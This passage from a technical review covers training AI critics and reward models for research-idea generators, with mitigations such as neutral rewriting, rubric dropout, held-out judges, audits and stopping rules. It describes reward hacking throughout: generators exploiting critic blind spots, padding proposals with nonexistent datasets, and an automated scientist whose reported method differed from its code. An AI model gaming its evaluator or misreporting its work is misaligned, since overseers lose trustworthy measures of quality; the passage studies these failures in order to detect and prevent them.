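*Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic of this kind for agents that improve machine-learning programs. The agent starts from a working program, the parent, and proposes a change that produces a child. The critic reads short descriptions of both and predicts whether the child will score higher than, the same as or lower than the parent. Another model writes the descriptions and leaves out persuasive claims. This critic learns from about 28,000 pairs of programs that agents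 had run, whereas the Chicago critics learned from scientists' ratings.

Training has three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes eight critiques of each pair without seeing the result, and one that predicts it correctly goes into the training set. If all eight are wrong, the prompt rules out the most common wrong answer and Gemini tries eight more times. If those fail too, Gemini sees the result and writes a critique to fit it.
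2. An open Qwen model with 9 or 35 billion parameters learns to imitate about 11,000 of these critiques.
3. Reinforcement learning on another 15,500 pairs gives the critic +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

Gemini had seen the result for 24% of the critiques, so some of their reasoning may be hindsight. The third step partly offsets this by rewarding only correct predictions.

On about 1,500 pairs kept out of training, the two critics were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. Both had to compare parent and child on a fixed list of criteria for each task. When the smaller critic's reasoning was not restricted in this way, reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%, and its analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts.

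The critics also helped choose ideas. In one test, an agent proposed 16 ideas at a time and ran only the most promising, for 30 experiments per task. On 20 tasks that the critics had not trained on, the average score was 30.4 with no critic, 32.1 with Gemini and 34.2 with either trained critic. The largest gain in the full benchmark was on language-model tasks, where the smaller critic raised the score from 18.0 to 32.6. Training does not explain this gain, because the same model without training raised the score to 32.5. In the other ten areas, the smaller critic's average gain was 1.6 points.

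Bai and colleagues then used the critics to train idea generators on a budget of 10,000 experiments. Each training step produced 256 ideas, so testing them all would use up the budget in about 40 steps. To run fewer experiments, they had the critic judge each idea 16 times. If at least 13 judgements agreed, the majority verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the system ran the experiment. Only 36.3% of ideas needed one, so the same budget lasted about 110 steps. The smaller generator then scored 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every idea was tested, and the larger one scored 24.6, compared with 19.3.

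The figure of 2.75 counts only experiments, so it leaves out the time and computing needed to run the critic 16 times per idea. The critic can also be confidently wrong. On the test pairs, the rule sent about 70% of the critic's mistakes to an experiment. If the critic is wrong about 37% of ideas, as the larger one was, roughly 11% of all ideas get a wrong verdict that no experiment corrects. A generator could learn to produce more of these ideas. Running experiments on a small random sample of the ideas the critic is confident about would show whether this is happening.

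A team without thousands of past results can start with an untrained model. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used one to predict which candidates were worth running. This raised a research agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting the model run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. With either version, the agent took about 15 hours to match the result it had reached in 24 hours without the model.

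Both systems work because a benchmark gives a score within hours. Where experiments take longer, a team will still need a critic that judges ideas from their descriptions alone.

### Removing rewards for wording

Such a critic can reward a description for how it sounds. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by rewriting every idea in neutral language before scoring it. They collected 2,000 ideas and had two PhD students and three language models rate them all. For each of these five judges, they trained a critic to predict that judge's ratings, then trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on the critic's scores.

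During this training, one fixed model removes promotional wording and unsupported certainty from each idea, and the critic scores the result. A separate fixed model grades the idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is:

*R* = *s*<sub>taste</sub> − Σ<sub>d</sub> (4 − *s*<sub>d</sub>) / 4 − *p*<sub>format</sub> − *p*<sub>length</sub>

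Here *s*<sub>taste</sub> is the critic's score and *s*<sub>d</sub> is the grade on dimension *d*, so each of the five weaknesses can subtract up to one point. A wrongly formatted answer loses two points. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters and rises to two points at 4,000.

To see what each part contributed, Gu and colleagues removed them one at a time from the system trained on the ratings of GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra then compared ideas from the full and reduced systems on 76 new requests:

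| Part removed | Full system preferred |
|---|---|
| Five quality penalties | 69 of 76 (91%) |
| Critic's taste score | 51 of 76 (67%) |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59%) |

The quality penalties clearly mattered most. The evidence for neutral rewriting is weak, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about 14% of the time. The critic had also been trained on Terra's ratings, so these comparisons measure how well the ideas suited Terra, not their quality as research. The two students preferred their own systems' ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 36 of 60 comparisons, also too few to rule out chance.

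Neutral rewriting takes one extra model call per idea, and the quality grades take another. Gu and colleagues have not yet checked how well the rewriting preserves content. A rewriter might turn a vague plan into a specific one, and the generator would then get credit for detail it didn't supply. A team can check whether rewriting helps by running the fixed-substance test on its critic with and without the rewriting step.

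Adding up separate scores has its own weakness, because the generator can settle on the few criteria that are easiest to satisfy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many scoring lists, so one trick can earn points on all of them. They leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, which takes one line of code and no extra judging. In the later part of training on science questions, a stronger judge gave the answers an average of 57.4 when training left out half the criteria and 50.4 when it used all of them. Quality still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

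### Updating the critic as the generator changes

A critic trained on a generator's early work may be less useful later, because the generator's mistakes change. Bai and colleagues describe one way this can happen. As the parent program improves, fewer changes beat it, so a critic can be right most of the time by always predicting failure, which would not help in choosing ideas.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, tested the value of updating on agents that act in simulated environments. Their critic explains what went wrong in an attempt and the agent tries again. The critic's reward depends on how far the score rises, from *s*<sub>o</sub> to *s*<sub>r</sub>:

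reward = ln( (1.1 − *s*<sub>o</sub>) / (1.1 − *s*<sub>r</sub>) )

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, so the critic still has a reason to look for small faults in good work. For a 4-billion-parameter agent, the results were:

| Task | No critic | Fixed critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
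| Simulated science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Searching for answers | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On two of the four tasks, using a fixed critic gave worse results than using no critic. But the fixed critic was apparently never trained, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of updating a critic from the benefit of training one at all.

Kim and colleagues separated these effects on writing tasks by alternating between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds. In each round, the critic trains first. It writes four criticisms of a draft, the generator revises the draft in response to each, and a judge model scores whether the criticism named a real weakness that the revision then fixed. Next, the generator trains on revisions that a judge preferred to the original drafts. Training the critic only once raised the generator's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3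 to 76.0, and alternating raised it to 76.7 with the same amount of data. The difference was larger when people judged the writing. Three students compared the two versions on 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the alternating version on 36 and the version with the critic trained once on 5.

Updating the critic can take very little extra work when the loop already runs experiments. Bai and colleagues updated their critics during a run using only results the agent had already obtained. Their better method improved the final solution in all eight comparisons, across four tasks and two critics. A simpler method that only rewarded correct predictions helped in four.

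The danger is that the critic and the generator move away from human judgement together. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in a system where one model writes questions and answers from documents, another learns to answer the questions, and the reward depends partly on whether the two agree. Over three rounds, the internal score kept improving while the share of cases in which both models agreed on a wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% in a smaller pair of models and from 0.3% to 8.8% in a larger pair.

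Using a separate model to score answers did not help when that model had trained on answers from the same documents. Dividing the documents into two groups and scoring each group with a model trained only on the other reduced the share of shared mistakes to 3.0% and 3.7%. Accuracy on search benchmarks was more than eight points higher than with the ordinary method. A research team could do something similar by training one critic on each half of its projects and using it to judge the other half, though it would need to train and run two critics. Errors that both models acquired in their original training would remain, as they do in panels of critics.

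A model judge does not always drift from human preferences during training. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue moral questions while the same model judged the arguments. Where the judge reached a clear verdict on a pair of arguments both before and after training, it picked the one people preferred about 82% of the time at both points.

There is less evidence for research papers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) improved a paper-writing agent and its reviewer together. A panel of four model reviewers accepted the agent's papers 1.78 times as often as those from a system with a fixed reviewer. But one of the four was a version of the system's own reviewer, adjusted to be harsher on AI-written text, and the acceptance rate does not show what human readers would think of the papers. A team that updates its critic needs a set of human-rated papers that neither the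 generator nor the critic trains on, and should measure the critic's agreement with those ratings after every update. The set must include papers from the current generator, or it will miss the generator's newest mistakes.

### Keeping the steering critic out of the reported results

Once a generator has trained on a critic's scores, those scores no longer reliably measure its quality, even if the critic is well maintained. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical consultations using a list of criteria. The model's score for covering the expected points rose by five, but its score for appropriateness, on criteria kept out of training, fell by 28 to less than half its starting level. Two other judges that saw only the answers preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same model family as the training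 critic found a smaller loss, which is a good reason to choose a held-out judge from a different family. In writing and dialogue tasks, however, both judges preferred the trained model's answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves three leading models from different families for evaluation. A criterion counts as met only if all three agree, so one lenient judge cannot raise the score.

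Model judges are still no substitute for opening the code. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *CodeScientist*, give the best example of how much a full audit changes the count. Their system combined ideas from published papers and tested them in code. A person picked 50 of about 2,000 generated ideas, added brief comments, and let the system try each one five times. The 250 attempts cost an average of $4.23 each. The system reported 19 discoveries, which then went through two checks:

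| Stage | What the reviewers examined | Discoveries left |
|---|---|---|
| System's own report | — | 19 |
| Three outside researchers | the papers | 13 |
| One of the developers | code, logs and repeat runs with more data | 6 |

All three outside reviewers had passed eight discoveries on both soundness and novelty, but four of the eight failed the last check. Three of the four disappeared when the developer repeated the experiment with a larger sample. The system flagged an idea if any one of its five attempts looked interesting, so it was bound to pick up some lucky results. In another case, the paper described an agent that built and checked a map of its surroundings before using it, but the code never used the map and chose actions at random.

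One person did the audit's final check and could only reject discoveries, not recover good ones that the outside reviewers had turned down. Jansen and colleagues call the six "candidate discoveries" because they may have missed faults in the long programs, and they rate the six as incremental at best. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a larger share may survive with current models. The experiments cost about $176 per surviving discovery, excluding the expert's time, which costs more.

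*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an automated alternative. It gives an agent data from one of 40 published studies, hides the original conclusions, and has a language model grade each of the agent's claims on 29 points. The judge looks at the analyses and files, and gives no points for tests the agent only proposed. Four coding agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned 78% to 81% of the points for traceable evidence, but only 11% to 16% for control tests and 9% to 14% for robustness.

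The developers offer these scores as automatic feedback for systems that improve their own research. This could be useful, because running more controls is usually good advice. But every score comes from a single fixed judge, a compressed version of GLM-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. The developers plan to compare the scores with human experts' judgments and to run a test with another judge, but they have done neither yet. Until they do, a rising score may mean that an agent is running better controls, or that it is producing files this judge grades generously. A team can use the benchmark to guide improvements if it also reports another measure, ideally an audit like CodeScientist's on a random sample of outputs.

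### How many human ratings a team needs

Human checks are expensive, and a check that is too small can miss a real change. To compare two versions of a generator, the number of ratings needed for each version is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *δ* is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The value 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

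| Difference to detect | Ratings per version |
|---|---|
| 1.0 point | about 35 |
| 0.5 points | about 141 |
| 0.25 points | about 565 |

Detecting a half-point difference takes 282 ratings in total, or 141 hours at half an hour each. The formula also assumes that every rating is of a different paper. If three people rate each paper and their ratings correlate at 0.2, the team needs about 198 ratings per version, but only 66 papers per version.

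Comparing matched papers can halve the total number of ratings needed. About 71 pairs are enough if both versions of the generator work from the same ideas and the ratings of the two resulting papers correlate at 0.5.

Model scores can also reduce the number of human ratings needed, but not by much. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard correction. The team takes the model's average score on a large set of outputs and subtracts the average amount by which the model overrated a smaller set that people also rated. With the best weighting, the percentage reduction in human ratings needed equals the squared correlation between model and human scores. At a correlation of 0.4, 141 ratings become about 119. In a test on chatbot answers, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time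 but the correlation was only 0.18, which would cut the ratings needed by about 3%. The team also has to remeasure the correction at every check, because a generator that learns to exploit the critic changes how much the critic overrates it.

### When to stop

The stopping rule is to stop when the critic's score has risen since the last check but the held-out ratings have not. In experiments on medical questions, Yang and colleagues trained a model on the scores of a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word, so they could not have used it throughout. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2%. After that, the stronger judge's score declined while the training judge's rose to 72%. The team continued to step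 600 to study the effect, but under the stopping rule they would have stopped soon after step 240 and kept the version from that step.

The rule depends on whether each score is rising or falling and ignores the gap between them. A judge that is always too generous shifts its whole curve upwards, but this cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. The errors of a held-out model judge can still change as the generator changes, so a team should treat scores that move in opposite directions as a reason to ask human reviewers.

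The team has to decide in advance how large a gain in human ratings counts as a rise. With 141 ratings per version and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 0.35 points, so only a larger gain counts. Under this cautious rule, a generator that really improves by half a point will fail one check in five, and over three such rounds there is a 49% chance of at least one unnecessary stop. That is usually acceptable, because the team can collect more ratings and resume.

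As a made-up example of the rule, a team might train a generator of research proposals on a critic's scores and check it every 100 steps. At each check, experts rate 141 proposals from the new version and 141 from the last version that passed, mixed together and unlabelled. Because the experts rate both versions afresh, a change in their strictness cannot be mistaken for a change in quality.

| Check | Critic's average score | Experts, earlier version | Experts, new version | Difference |
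|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | rises from 5.0 to 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 ± 0.35 |
| Step 200 | rises from 5.6 to 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | +0.1 ± 0.35 |

The critic's scores show the same progress at both checks. At step 100 the experts agree, and training continues. At step 200 their ratings have barely moved, and a gain of half a point is outside the margin of error, which triggers the rule. The team goes back to the version from step 100 and reads the proposals whose scores rose most. Nearly all now propose tests on five extra datasets, most of which do not exist. The team adds a check that each named dataset is available, confirms that proposing tests on unavailable datasets no longer raises the critic's score, and resumes training from step 100.

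The two checks took 564 ratings, or 282 hours at half an hour each. Because the team used those ratings to choose which version to keep, they no longer count as held-out evaluation. The team's published figure has to come from new experts who compare the final version with the starting version.
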